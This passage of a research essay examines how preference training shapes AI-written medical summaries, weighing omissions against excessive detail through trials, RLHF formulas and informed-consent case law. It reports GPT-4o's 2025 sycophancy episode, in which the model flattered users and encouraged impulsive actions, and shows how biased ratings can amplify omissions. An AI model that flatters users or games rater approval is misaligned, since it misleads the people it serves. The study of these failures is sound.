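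Steitz and colleagues' figures also don't isolate the effect of detail, because an abnormal result is worse news than a normal one and some worry is reasonable. *Effects of diagnostic information, per se, on patient outcomes* (2008) comes closer. In this randomised trial, 246 people with recent back pain or nerve pain had an MRI scan. Half received their results within 48 hours. In the other half, neither the patients nor their doctors saw the results. Six weeks later, the two groups had recovered about equally well. Ratings of general health improved more among those who didn't know their results, but none of the many other measures differed, so this could be a chance finding.

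The wording of spine reports may cause needless worry. *Consumer understanding of terms used in imaging reports* tested common terms for findings in the lower back, and all of them raised concerns that were probably unwarranted. Most participants still wanted access to their reports.

The woman's nodule is different because she has to know about it. Xanthos describes a survey of people with lung nodules in which, at six to eight weeks, 32.2% reported mild distress, 9.4% moderate distress and 7.2% severe distress. Only about 6% of the patients in the underlying trial responded, and distressed people may have been more likely to respond. Those who had not heard promptly from a clinician about their nodule were more distressed, which counts against withholding the finding to spare people's feelings. Explaining the finding may help. In another project, 84 of 101 patients with small nodules said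 they felt less anxious after receiving a fact sheet, though there was no comparison group.

Much of this distress is probably brief. A review of 16 studies, also cited by Xanthos, found that people without symptoms became more anxious soon after learning from screening that they had a condition other than cancer. The evidence for lasting effects was limited and inconsistent.

### Symptoms that people expect

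A nocebo effect is a harmful change in how someone feels that comes from negative expectations, not from the drug or disease itself. The best-known example in this area is *Finasteride 5 mg and sexual side effects* (2007), a trial in 120 men with enlarged prostates. All took finasteride for a year without knowing its name. Researchers told a random half that the drug could cause erectile dysfunction, lower libido and problems with ejaculation, but that these were uncommon. Among the 107 men who completed the trial, 43.6% of those who heard the warning reported at least one of these problems, compared with 15.3% of the others.

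Some of the gap may reflect reporting, since a man who has heard of a side effect is more likely to notice it and mention it on a questionnaire. The same problem affects a similar trial in *Nocebo effects in long-term health conditions* (Church, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a review of 13 experiments. In that trial, 43.3% of men who knew that the prostate drug silodosin could reduce semen volume reported this effect, compared with 13.3% of men who didn't know. Silodosin does reduce semen volume, so the warning may have helped men recognise the change.

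Reviews disagree about how reliably warnings cause symptoms. *The “Are You OK?” Paradox* concludes that detailed warnings are consistently linked to more reported symptoms and to people stopping treatment. Church and colleagues found more mixed results. More intense warnings about acupuncture did not significantly increase side effects among 152 people with back pain. Psychiatric outpatients who received detailed information about their medicines reported fewer side effects than those who didn't, and were less likely to stop treatment. That study was not randomised, but it suggests that warnings can prepare people as well as frighten them. People who have never heard of a side effect can't decide whether to risk it, and may not tell a doctor when it happens.

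This evidence matters most for summaries that explain a prescription. K doesn't mention any drugs, but its line about the spine might have a similar effect. In *The catastrophization effects of an MRI report on the patient and surgeon* (2021), 44 people with back pain heard either a factual explanation of their MRI report or reassurance that the findings were normal changes. After six weeks of treatment, those who heard the factual explanation had less pain relief and poorer function. The trial was small, and the larger 2008 trial found no such difference between people who knew their results and people who didn't. Perhaps the harm comes from hearing about the findings without hearing that they are normal.

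### Tests that lead to more tests

*Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings* (Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 376 American doctors of internal medicine about incidental findings that had led to cascades of further calls, visits, tests or treatment. Most of the doctors (86.7%) said that a cascade had harmed a patient. Psychological harm to patients was reported by 68.4% of doctors, financial harm by 57.5% and physical harm by 15.6%. But 90.9% had also seen a cascade uncover something important and treatable. Useless cascades were more frequent than useful ones. At least once a month, 31.1% of doctors saw a useless cascade and 14.8% saw a useful one.

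These percentages count doctors, so they don't show how often a finding harms a patient. The survey does suggest how a summary could contribute to harm. Of the doctors who had investigated their most recent incidental finding, 20.1% gave the patient's request as one reason. A patient who reads about a cyst in K, with no indication that it is harmless, has a reason to make that request.

*A Just Standard* describes a UK Biobank study that measured the trade-off by comparing two ways of looking for incidental findings in research scans of 1,000 healthy volunteers.

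| Method | Volunteers with a finding | Serious diagnosis | No serious diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A radiologist reviewed every scan | 179 | 21 | 158 |
| A radiographer flagged suspicious scans for a radiologist | 18 | 5 | 13 |

The full review led to 16 more serious diagnoses and 145 more false alarms, or about nine false alarms for each extra diagnosis. Diagnosing a serious condition early doesn't necessarily help the patient. Many volunteers said the experience had affected their emotional wellbeing, finances or work, and most of these volunteers turned out to have nothing serious.

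Nobody knew in advance which of the volunteers' findings were serious. But the woman's radiologist has already looked at the cyst, the pouches and the spine and decided that none needs action, so leaving these findings out of a summary carries much less risk than leaving scans unread.

### Wording and order

A writer can also keep minor findings and explain them better. In *The impact of choosing words carefully*, Karran, Medalian and colleagues (2017) asked 660 people online to imagine that they had hurt their back. Some then read a standard scan report, while others read one with a reworded summary, with or without figures on how common such findings are in healthy people. The reworded reports left people with more positive views of their backs and their recovery. In the 2021 MRI study, researchers also wrote up 20 scans in a routine style and a less alarming one. When reading the less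 alarming versions, three of the four groups of health professionals judged the spine problems less severe and recommended less intensive treatment.

The largest trial found little effect on care. In *The Effect of Including Benchmark Prevalence Data of Common Imaging Findings*, Jarvik, Meier and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 98 American clinics to different start dates for adding information to spine scan reports about how often the same findings occur in people without back pain. Among 238,886 patients, the amount of spine care over the next year was almost the same either way (a difference of −0.7%, 95% confidence interval −2.9% to 1.5%). The patients' own doctors prescribed opioids slightly less often when reports included the information (36.2% against 37.0%), but this difference largely disappeared when the researchers counted all prescribers. The information didn't seem to do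 harm, since emergency visits and deaths did not rise.

These results are compatible because Karran and colleagues measured beliefs about an imaginary injury, while Jarvik and colleagues measured care after reports written for clinicians. Neither group tested whether a reassuring explanation written for patients would lead them to ask for fewer tests.

The evidence on how to word side effects is similar. *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects* (Kube, Kelley and colleagues, 2026) found that people generally expected fewer side effects when they read, for example, that 99% of patients would not have one than when they read that 1% would. In a second experiment, 179 volunteers tried an inert cream after hearing that it might cause itching. The framing made no difference to how many reported itching, but this was a weak test because only 11% did. Another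 approach is to explain the nocebo effect. *Identifying the psychological effects of nocebo education* found that this lowered people's expectations of side effects without upsetting them, but Xanthos notes that it can also make people keener to avoid information about side effects.

Adding information can reduce demand for treatment. In one experiment that Xanthos describes, 1,435 women said which treatment they would prefer for a partner's hypothetical diagnosis. When the diagnosis was called cancer, fuller information about benefits and harms lowered their preference for treatment aimed at a cure by 10.3 percentage points.

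There is less evidence on the order of facts. The closest is another of Peters and colleagues' experiments, in which people chose better hospitals when the researchers made only the more important measure easier to evaluate. A summary could do something similar by putting the chest scan ahead of the minor findings. For the woman with the kidney stone, a writer could add one sentence to the end of summary S:

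> Your scan also showed some common changes that need no treatment: a kidney cyst, small pouches in your bowel wall and mild wear in your lower spine.

This version has all five findings from K, but the reader learns that the last three are harmless before she learns what they are. It would suit a patient who wants to know everything or who plans to open the full report. It is 27 words longer, and she is slightly more likely to forget the chest scan.

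### Why S is not halfway between R and K

Summary S includes two of the five findings, chosen because the stone explains her pain and the nodule needs a scan. It is the longest of the three summaries at 51 words, compared with 46 for K and 27 for R, so it is not a compromise in length between the other two. A summary halfway between R and K could include three findings, but if those were the stone, the cyst and the pouches, it would be as dangerous as R and would also give her two harmless findings to worry about.

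Neither length nor the number of findings is therefore a good training target. Rewarding short summaries would push a model towards R, and rewarding complete ones would push it towards K.

### Comparing the two kinds of harm

| | A missing fact, as in R | Too much detail, as in K |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Can be fatal | Mostly worry, cost and needless tests, occasionally physical harm or a missed instruction |
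| Frequency | Rare, since at most about 2% of such nodules are cancer | Probably common |
| Delay | Months or years | Worry starts at once, and tests may follow within weeks |
| Visibility | Hidden from anyone without the record | The extra text is obvious, but some of its effects are not |

The earlier estimate for R was up to five or six extra deaths among 1,000 women with this scan. If all 1,000 learned about the nodule and reacted like the surveyed nodule patients, about 70 would be severely distressed at six to eight weeks and about 90 moderately distressed. Both estimates are probably too high. Most people would still accept that much distress to prevent several deaths, and S is as certain to cause it as K is.

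Leaving out the cyst, by contrast, does her no medical harm, while mentioning it might worry her or lead to a pointless test. The severity of omissions is therefore a reason to include facts that call for action, but not every fact. Too much detail can also cause the same harm as an omission. If one woman in ten missed K's line about the chest scan, K would cause about a tenth as many late diagnoses as R.

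Raters can notice excess detail much more easily than missing facts. Long lists and unfamiliar words are visible in the summary, and the GPs in Shemtob and colleagues' study readily marked content as superfluous. But if a summary omits a nodule, a rater without the record has no reason to look for one. Preference pairs are therefore likely to penalise unwanted detail more consistently than dangerous omissions, even though the omissions can do more damage.

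Raters won't always penalise extra detail, though. A rater who prefers summary K because it seems thorough can't know that a patient who read it never booked her chest scan.

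## Models trained on clinicians' feedback and on users' feedback

The most direct way to find out how much the choice of raters matters would be to train two copies of one summariser, one on patients' preferences and the other on clinicians' preferences between the same pairs of summaries. Researchers would then test both on new records, counting the omissions, the unsupported statements and the readers who missed a follow-up. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The available evidence is indirect, because it comes from chatbots or from summarisers trained on only one kind of feedback.

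### Training on what patients value most

The closest experiment is on therapy chatbots rather than summaries. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) surveyed 335 people who had recently had a mental health disorder. Of these, 62.7% said empathy was the most important quality in a therapist's replies. The team turned 150 of the responses into patient profiles. GPT-5 played these patients and ranked replies to posts from mental health forums, separately for each quality.

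The team used the rankings to tune copies of a small Mistral model with DPO. One copy learned from the empathy rankings alone, and another from the empathy and safety rankings together. These copies and other models replied to 600 new posts. GPT-5, playing patients it had not played during training, compared the copies' replies with those of the other models.

| Training | Comparisons won on empathy | Comparisons won on safety |
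|---|---|---|
| Empathy alone | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| Empathy and safety | 77.6% | 62.6% |

The model trained on empathy alone still ranked above the untrained model on safety, but its safety improved much less than that of the copy also trained on safety rankings. This difference is due to the criteria, not the raters, because GPT-5 played the role of patients even when it judged safety.

Clinicians later compared the untrained model with a version trained on safety and five qualities from the patient survey. They preferred the trained version on every criterion, including safety, so training on what patients value doesn't have to make a model less acceptable to clinicians. However, the clinicians agreed with one another about safety only slightly more than they would by chance.

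### Training on users' approval

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the episode doesn't show what effect the ratings would have had alone.

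Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but a small group of users liked the new version. OpenAI followed the users and later called this the wrong decision. The experts were specialists in model behaviour, not clinicians, and none had explicitly identified sycophancy, but they had noticed a problem that users' approval did not reveal.

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might help with flattery, which people can tire of, but it would help less with a summary like R, which almost all the women could still rate well a year later.

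As with the fever warning, training can magnify a small bias in ratings. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes an unwanted behaviour more common. In the ideal case, RLHF multiplies the original probability of each draft by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drift, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that a share $p$ of a summariser's drafts omit the lung nodule. After training, the share is

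$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ among drafts that omit the nodule and $m_0$ is the average among drafts that include it. Omissions become more common whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. Shapira and colleagues were writing about agreement with users' false beliefs, but this part of their proof applies to any behaviour.

Suppose 10% of drafts omit the nodule before training. Lay raters who can't see the record choose these drafts over the others 55% of the time because the drafts are shorter and calmer, not because the raters want the nodule left out. With $\beta = 0.1$, training would raise the share of drafts without the nodule from 10% to about 45%. If clinicians who can see the record chose the complete drafts 55% of the time instead, the share would fall to about 1.5%.

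Under the formula, a summariser that never omits the nodule before this training can't learn to omit it, because $p$ is zero. Better starting models are therefore at less risk from biased raters. But $e^{r/\beta}$ rises so steeply that a few very high-scoring drafts that omit the nodule can make omissions more common, even if such drafts score lower on average. The same could happen if the raters are clinicians who favour brevity.

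### Physicians' rubrics

OpenAI has also collected feedback from physicians. Its *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that by January 2026 more than 260 physicians had given feedback on its models' answers over 600,000 times. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), also from OpenAI, reports that by June they had reviewed more than 700,000 answers. The physicians assess whether an answer is accurate, clear, complete, suitably cautious and useful, and OpenAI turns their comments into rubrics.

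The best-known result is HealthBench, a public set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with its own rubric written by physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) quotes two of its criteria. An answer earns 7 points if it states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed dose. About 70% of HealthBench's criteria describe something a good answer should include.

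Users who give a thumbs-up judge only what is in the answer, so their feedback doesn't penalise omissions as a rubric can. Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench to grade Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers that appear above search results. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6% for completeness. Their purpose may explain some of that gap, since they averaged 283 words and physicians may expect more from a full consultation.

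The drawback of such rubrics is that nearly every case needs a new one. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 14% of HealthBench's criteria can be reused in other conversations. The paper's own test, from Amazon, applies the same 102 criteria to every conversation between an AI agent and a simulated patient. Licensed clinicians checked and helped refine the scoring, including the scores for helpfulness and conversation quality. General criteria take less work to write, but a grader applying one such as "mentions findings that need follow-up" still has to search the record for those findings, such as a nodule.

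PatientAgentBench also tests whether an agent recognises how urgently someone needs care. Across ten models, between 32% and 88% of conversations passed this test. The weaker agents often carried out an administrative request, such as booking an appointment, without first asking about symptoms. These results compare models of very different ability, so they don't show what clinicians' feedback contributes.

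OpenAI's own results have the same limitation. The company asked physicians to write answers to typical health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians compared these answers with those of several models. The reviewers rated GPT-5.5 Instant, a free model released in May 2026, above the physicians on every criterion, and found that it missed fewer warning signs. OpenAI credits both the physicians' work and general advances in its models, but the comparison can't separate their effects. Physicians also set the standard and judged the results, so the comparison doesn't show whether patients understood the answers or became healthier as a result.

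It is also unclear how directly the physicians' views enter training. OpenAI says their feedback shapes how its models respond, but mostly describes the rubrics as a way of measuring progress. Patients who connect their own records to ChatGPT Health have even less influence, because OpenAI doesn't use those conversations to train its foundation models. This protects their privacy but excludes feedback from people reading about their own results.

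### Clinicians' edits

An edit contains more information than a score, but it can contain facts that were missing from the model's input. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, examined 30,000 visit notes drafted by AI software from the company Abridge. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes clinicians edited contained at least one addition that the model's input didn't support. The clinician might have seen a new lab result, for example, or spoken to a colleague. The additions may well be true, but a model that learns to imitate them may start making up lab results.

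The real notes are private, so the team tested this on a public set of hospital records. Three small models drafted summaries of hospital stays, and GPT-5.5 edited the drafts to match what clinicians had written about the same patients. The team then trained each model on its edited drafts. The resulting summaries included more of what clinicians had recorded, but were less faithful to the notes they summarised. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5.

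Jeong and colleagues then undid the unsupported edits and trained the models again. The summaries still generally covered more of the clinicians' content, with little or no loss of accuracy. The model whose score had fallen so far now wrote summaries averaging 220 words, up from 109 before any training. In a small check on ten hospital stays, nurse practitioners found the new summaries at least as well supported as the untrained models' summaries for nine stays. For eight stays, they found the untrained models' summaries better supported than those from models trained on the raw edits.

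GPT-5.5 both imitated the clinicians and chose which edits to undo, so real clinicians' edits might be harder to sort. For one of the models, GPT-5.5's judgements of whether the record supported an edit matched clinicians' judgements about 78% of the time. The public records may also lack notes that the clinicians had, which would make some supported facts look unsupported.

Missing information probably also explains why the model that Seethakantha and colleagues trained to imitate clinicians' discharge instructions made more errors. It had only the hospital-course note, while clinicians normally use other sources as well. The number of procedures in its instructions that were missing from the note rose from 2 to 11, as might be expected if the model had learned that instructions usually mention procedures but lacked the information to tell which ones had taken place.

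In both cases the clinicians may have judged well. The training went wrong because they knew more than the model did, so choosing better clinicians would not solve the problem.

### Pairs that don't depend on anyone's taste

Developers can also build preference pairs without asking anyone which text they prefer. In an early example from 2023, Mishra and colleagues told ChatGPT to make good summaries worse, using equal numbers of additions and omissions and keeping the length almost the same. Two medical students who checked the edits thought the omissions did most of the damage, so the pairs probably taught the models mainly not to leave out important facts.

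DPO on 5,000 notes modestly raised a Llama 2 model's score for how well its medical terms matched those in the original discharge instructions, from 20.2 to 22.1 out of 100. Omitting a relevant term and adding an irrelevant one both lower this score, and the team didn't count omissions separately.

Keeping the two texts in each pair so similar was probably wise. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026), a study of models that describe medical images, found that DPO gave little reward to medical phrases. When the preferred answers were reference texts, the models learned to reward style instead. If a developer paired a clinician's polished summary with a clumsy AI draft, a summariser could learn to imitate the clinician's style without becoming more accurate.

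Seethakantha and colleagues used DPO to favour drafts revised after an automatic check. All of the improvement came from a drop in statements unsupported by the note, from 21 to 7, while statements that contradicted the note stayed at 8. This checker looks for medical terms that appear in the summary but not in the source, so it may miss a sentence that misstates the source using terms found in it.

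Nobody counted omissions in that experiment either, so the model may have avoided unsupported statements by saying less. There is reason to doubt this, because the model was also instructed to add important missing facts when revising drafts, and clinicians' ratings of the summaries' relevance rose from 3.23 to 3.90 out of 5.

The most careful attempt to prevent omissions is by Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*. A small Llama model wrote eight summaries for each of 2,160 extracts from the records of 72 patients. A second model, trained on statements that clinicians had checked against the records, labelled each sentence as supported by the record, contradicted by it or not addressed in it. Each summary then received a score:

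$$U = n_s - 3n_c - 0.5n_a + 0.25\min(n, 12) - \text{penalties}$$

Here $n_s$, $n_c$ and $n_a$ are the numbers of supported, contradicted and unaddressed sentences, and $n$ is their total. The penalties are for repetition and remarks about the summary itself. A pair of summaries entered the training data only if their scores differed by at least 2, their lengths differed by no more than 6 sentences, and the worse summary contained a sentence that the checker confidently labelled as contradicted. This left 1,513 pairs.

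Only about 29% of the checker's confident labels were correct, and it found about 18% of the real contradictions. Training still worked, because a summary with many flagged sentences is probably worse than one with none, even if several of the flags are mistaken. On extracts from 20 new patients, the share of contradicted statements fell from 11.6% to 6.4%, as measured using GPT-4o, which was not used in training. The number of supported statements per summary rose from 12.0 to 14.6, so the improvement did not come from making fewer statements.

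Liu and colleagues tested the safeguards for content and repetition by removing them and rebuilding the pairs. The preferred summaries then had an average of 1.6 fewer statements than the rejected ones. Models trained on these pairs made more contradicted statements and fewer supported ones than models trained with the safeguards, and they repeated themselves more. Training a summariser with a checker that only counts errors can therefore make it leave things out, and training it on ratings from people who can't see the record might do the same.

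The benefit shrank on records that were less like the training data. Among 1,000 other patients from later years at the same hospital, the share of contradicted statements fell only from 11.2% to 10.2%. Two researchers, neither of them a practising clinician, compared summaries without knowing their source and mostly favoured the trained model, both for accuracy and for keeping important information.

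Even with these safeguards, the method scores summaries by how much they include and ignores how important the content is. Summaries R, K and S each have three sentences, and the record supports all nine. Each summary would score $3 + 0.25 \times 3 = 3.75$, so the method would discard any pair made from them. A model would therefore learn nothing about the missing nodule, and someone would still have to decide which facts matter to the reader.

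### Who rates and how they rate

The users and physicians who gave feedback had different tasks as well as different training, so comparing the sycophantic GPT-4o with the models that physicians helped to improve is not enough to conclude that clinicians' feedback is safer.

| Feedback | Task | What the person can see |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT users' thumbs | React to an answer | The answer and their own situation |
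| Physicians' reviews at OpenAI | Assess accuracy, clarity, completeness, caution and usefulness | An example answer |
| Clinicians' edits | Make a note fit to sign | The draft, the record and the patient |

Changing only the question can reverse a judge's preference. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026), a language model compared two systems' summaries of 200 hospital stays. One question was about facts supported by the record that the summaries had left out, and another was about supported facts they had added. The judge gave clear answers to both questions for 135 stays, and for 102 of those it preferred one system on the first question and the other system on the second. The judge and the summaries were the same, so only the question can explain these reversals. Neither system clearly won on overall quality.

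Rating smaller pieces of text also changes the result. *CQA-Eval* (2025) studied answers to clinical questions, some written by physicians and some by AI. Physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness when annotators rated each answer as a whole, but 0.99 when they rated it sentence by sentence. The physicians' answers were short, and annotators rating whole answers had probably mistaken length for content. Rating by sentence would remove that bias, but it would also give summary R full marks, because every sentence in R is true.

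Access to the record seems to matter at least as much as the task. The automatic checkers did not draw on clinical experience, but they improved summaries because they could compare each statement with the record. Clinicians' edits made summaries less accurate when the edits included facts from outside the record.

There is less evidence about the effect of time. In Seegmiller and colleagues' study, the clinicians who imagined having unlimited time were writing replies, not rating them. It would be useful to know whether a patient who spent ten minutes on a pair of summaries would notice more than a clinician who spent one minute.

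Some ratings may hardly reflect a preference. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked people to choose between unfamiliar texts on general subjects, then secretly swapped some of their choices. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. If raters of medical summaries are as easily misled about their own choices, many of their labels may depend on how the question was asked. Developers might also miss the problem, because Wu found that when half the training labels were wrong, reward scores kept rising even though picking the drafts with the highest reward was no better than picking at random.

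A fair comparison of patients and clinicians would give both groups the same pairs of summaries, the same question, the same amount of time and the same access to the record. Most patients couldn't use a raw record, so a third group, also made up of patients, could receive a plain-language list of everything the scan found. If this group rejected summary R as often as the clinicians did, the difference between the first group of patients and the clinicians would be mainly due to what they had been able to see.

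## Who is entitled to decide what a patient is told

Even a fair comparison of patients and clinicians would only show which group judges summaries more accurately, not whose judgement should count when both know the facts and still disagree. Suppose a clinician correctly predicts that the woman with the kidney stone will worry about her harmless cyst and gain nothing from hearing about it. The clinician could be right about this and still not be entitled to keep the finding from her.

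Courts have considered a similar question for decades, in lawsuits by patients whose doctors had not warned them about a risk of treatment. They had to decide whether a doctor's duty to inform depends on what doctors customarily say or on what a patient would want to know.

### From medical custom to the patient's needs

English law at first let the medical profession's own custom decide what patients should be told. Brooke (2015), in *Patients, Doctors and the Law (1963-2003)*, describes the case that set this rule, *Bolam* (1957). Mr Bolam, a patient in a mental hospital, received electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant. The spasms fractured both his hip sockets, and nobody had warned him of any risk. His expert witness said he always mentioned possible fractures to patients. A doctor on the hospital's side did not mention the risks unless patients asked, because he didn't want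 to give a mentally ill person the chance to refuse the only treatment that could help. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper. Brooke, a former appeal judge, points out that this let the medical profession set its own standard, whereas judges never let solicitors do the same.

The classic American decision against relying on custom is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), from a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. A 19-year-old with back pain had spinal surgery without being told that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis. He was partly paralysed afterwards, although a fall from his hospital bed may have been the cause. His surgeon thought that mentioning the risk might put patients off surgery they needed.

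When the D.C. Circuit considered what doctors must tell patients, most American courts that had already ruled on the question looked to what doctors customarily disclosed. The D.C. Circuit doubted that any real custom existed, and suspected that doctors who testified about one might just be giving their own opinions. It held that a doctor must disclose material risks, meaning those that would probably matter to a reasonable person deciding about the treatment in what the doctor knows or should know to be the patient's position.

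Twenty years later, Australia's highest court extended this test to the individual patient in *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992). A woman who was almost blind in her right eye had surgery on that eye. The surgery triggered inflammation in her good eye, and she lost her sight in that one too. This happens in about one in 14,000 such operations, and some reputable doctors testified that they wouldn't have warned her. But she had questioned the surgeon incessantly about complications, and had asked whether something could be put over her good eye to protect it. The court held that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that the particular patient would probably consider it significant.

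British courts took longer to change. In *Sidaway v. Bethlem Royal Hospital Governors and Ors* (1985), the House of Lords considered whether patients have a legal right to know the risks of treatment or doctors have discretion over what to disclose. The majority largely left disclosure to medical opinion, though they expected doctors to answer direct questions truthfully.

The UK Supreme Court ended that approach in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, had told her obstetrician more than once that she was worried about delivering a large baby. Diabetic mothers face a 9 to 10% risk that the baby's shoulders will get stuck. The obstetrician didn't mention this risk because the baby seldom suffers serious harm, and because she believed that women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests.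 The baby's shoulders got stuck, and the lack of oxygen caused cerebral palsy.

The UK Supreme Court adopted both parts of the Australian test, and held that doctors must also make patients aware of reasonable alternative treatments. It added that whether a risk is material depends on its nature and its effect on the patient's life, as well as its probability. The judges also criticised the idea that patients should have to ask about risks, because those who know least about a risk are the least able to ask and have the greatest need to be told.

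### What doctors still decide

The duty to mention reasonable alternatives does not settle who decides which alternatives are reasonable. *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), a UK Supreme Court case, concerned a man who died of a cardiac arrest the day after leaving hospital, where doctors had treated him for chest pain. His cardiologist had not told him that anti-inflammatory drugs were an option. She didn't think they were appropriate, because he was not in pain when she saw him and had no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart.

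The court held that the *Bolam* test still applies to this decision. Suppose a condition has ten possible treatments and a doctor considers four of them reasonable. If a responsible body of medical opinion supports that view, the doctor must tell the patient about all four, including those the doctor wouldn't recommend, but need not mention the other six.

In the United Kingdom, clinicians therefore use their professional judgement to decide which treatments are reasonable options, but the patient's perspective determines which risks of those treatments are material. If the woman's stone didn't pass by itself, a urologist would decide which ways of removing it were suitable. But if she were an airline pilot, a small risk of sudden pain weeks later might be material to her even if most patients would ignore it.

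The dead man's family raised the serious objection that a doctor's view of what is "clinically suitable" can contain a value judgement the patient doesn't share. Mrs Montgomery's obstetrician, for example, might have said that a caesarean was not a reasonable option for her. The court answered that no responsible body of medical opinion would have agreed. That protects patients from one doctor's personal values, but offers less protection when many doctors share them. But the family's alternative could have required doctors to describe treatments they thought unsuitable.

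These cases govern what a doctor must tell a patient about treatment, not what data a developer trains on. A patient normally wins compensation only if the undisclosed risk comes true and a warning would have prevented the harm. Choosing to train on clinicians' or patients' preferences neither breaks nor satisfies the rule in *Montgomery*. The woman's lung nodule isn't even a risk of treatment, although the D.C. Circuit noted that due care may also require a doctor to tell a patient about an abnormality or about care to seek in future.

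The reasoning in these cases is still useful for thinking about raters. The materiality test concerns what a patient would think if she knew about the risk, and a lay rater can't judge that when both drafts she is comparing omit the nodule. The D.C. Circuit also said that courts usually need medical experts to identify the risks of a treatment, but not to show that a risk would matter to a patient.

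### Withholding a fact to protect the patient

All three courts that rejected custom kept an exception for disclosure that would itself do harm. The D.C. Circuit had in mind patients who become too ill or distraught on hearing of a risk to decide rationally, or who might suffer psychological damage. In *Montgomery*, the UK Supreme Court allowed doctors to withhold a risk if they reasonably consider that disclosing it would be "seriously detrimental to the patient's health".

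The exception is narrow because a broad one would defeat the rule. Neither court allowed a doctor to stay silent just because the patient might refuse a treatment the doctor thinks necessary. The obstetrician in *Montgomery* had a general policy of not disclosing the risk for that kind of reason, so the exception did not cover her.

On this reasoning, the severe distress that some people with lung nodules feel wouldn't justify leaving nodules out of everyone's summaries. The exception depends on how a fact would affect a particular patient, which a rater who has never met her can't judge.

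### The case for patients

The woman with the kidney stone will have to live with the consequences of her summary, so she has the strongest claim to decide what she needs to know. Her decisions also depend on more than medicine. In *Montgomery*, the UK Supreme Court observed that patients differ in how they weigh a longer life against a better one, or physical appearance against relief from pain. Clinicians can't rank these on medical grounds, and they often guess patients' priorities wrongly.

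The court also objected that, under the *Bolam* test, what a patient hears could depend on how much respect her doctor has for patients. Training on preference pairs could create the same problem. If many of the clinicians who label the pairs believe that patients can't cope with uncertainty, the model will learn to leave uncertainty out for every reader.

But this argument gives each patient authority only over her own information, so it doesn't justify letting a panel of lay raters decide what other patients are told. A proxy patient who prefers summary R to summary S has no nodule and bears none of the risk.

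### The case for clinicians

Patients can make little use of a right to decide what they are told if they don't know what information there is. Clinicians know what is missing from a summary, and even the D.C. Circuit accepted that the doctor must first select what to disclose, because ordinarily only the doctor can identify the dangers. In *McCulloch*, the British Medical Association argued that too much information can be as unhelpful as too little if it obstructs understanding, and the UK Supreme Court agreed that filtering information is important.

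Clinicians are also held responsible for errors. If the woman's cancer goes unnoticed because her doctor sent summary R, she may sue the doctor but won't sue a volunteer who once preferred a similar text. It seems unfair to hold people responsible for a text they can't control.

Responsibility can also distort judgement. Brooke, who represented the hospital at the *Sidaway* trial, remembers a witness who had moved to North Carolina, where he had to give patients long printed lists of every rare outcome before they could consent. The witness begged the judge not to impose the same requirement on English doctors. Someone who fears being sued has a reason to prefer summary K, because it leaves nothing out.

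Clinicians hired to label training data usually don't treat the patients who will read the summaries, so the argument from responsibility applies to them only weakly. The argument from expertise is much stronger, provided that they have the patient's record. But knowing that a fact is missing from a summary doesn't entitle anyone to decide how much it should matter to the patient. In *Montgomery*, the UK Supreme Court similarly distinguished knowing the risks from deciding whether to discuss them.

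### Readers who differ from the raters

A majority of raters, whether patients or clinicians, may not represent a given reader. Most people have two good eyes, and many of them might rate a warning about a 1 in 14,000 risk to the eye not being operated on as clutter. For the woman in *Rogers*, who had only one good eye, that risk was the most important fact about the operation.

Training can make this problem much worse. Suppose 80% of raters prefer summary S with the extra sentence about the cyst, the pouches and the spine, and 20% prefer it without. With $\beta = 0.1$, training to the optimum would multiply the model's odds of writing the longer version by $(0.8/0.2)^{10}$, or about a million. Readers who prefer the shorter version would almost never get it. The result would be the same if the raters were clinicians divided in the same way.

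Raters can be unusually well educated, as Afolabi and colleagues' raters were, so the minority may also be larger among readers than among raters. People who read poorly or speak another language at home may need a different summary from the one well-educated raters would choose.

Differences in literacy and language should mostly affect how a summary explains a fact, not whether the patient hears it. The High Court of Australia said that the doctor's skill lies in communicating the information in terms the patient seems able to understand. In *Montgomery*, the UK Supreme Court held that "bombarding the patient with technical information" she can't be expected to grasp doesn't fulfil the duty to inform. A woman who can't read K therefore has a claim to something like S, in her own language if necessary, but her reading ability wouldn't justify giving her R.

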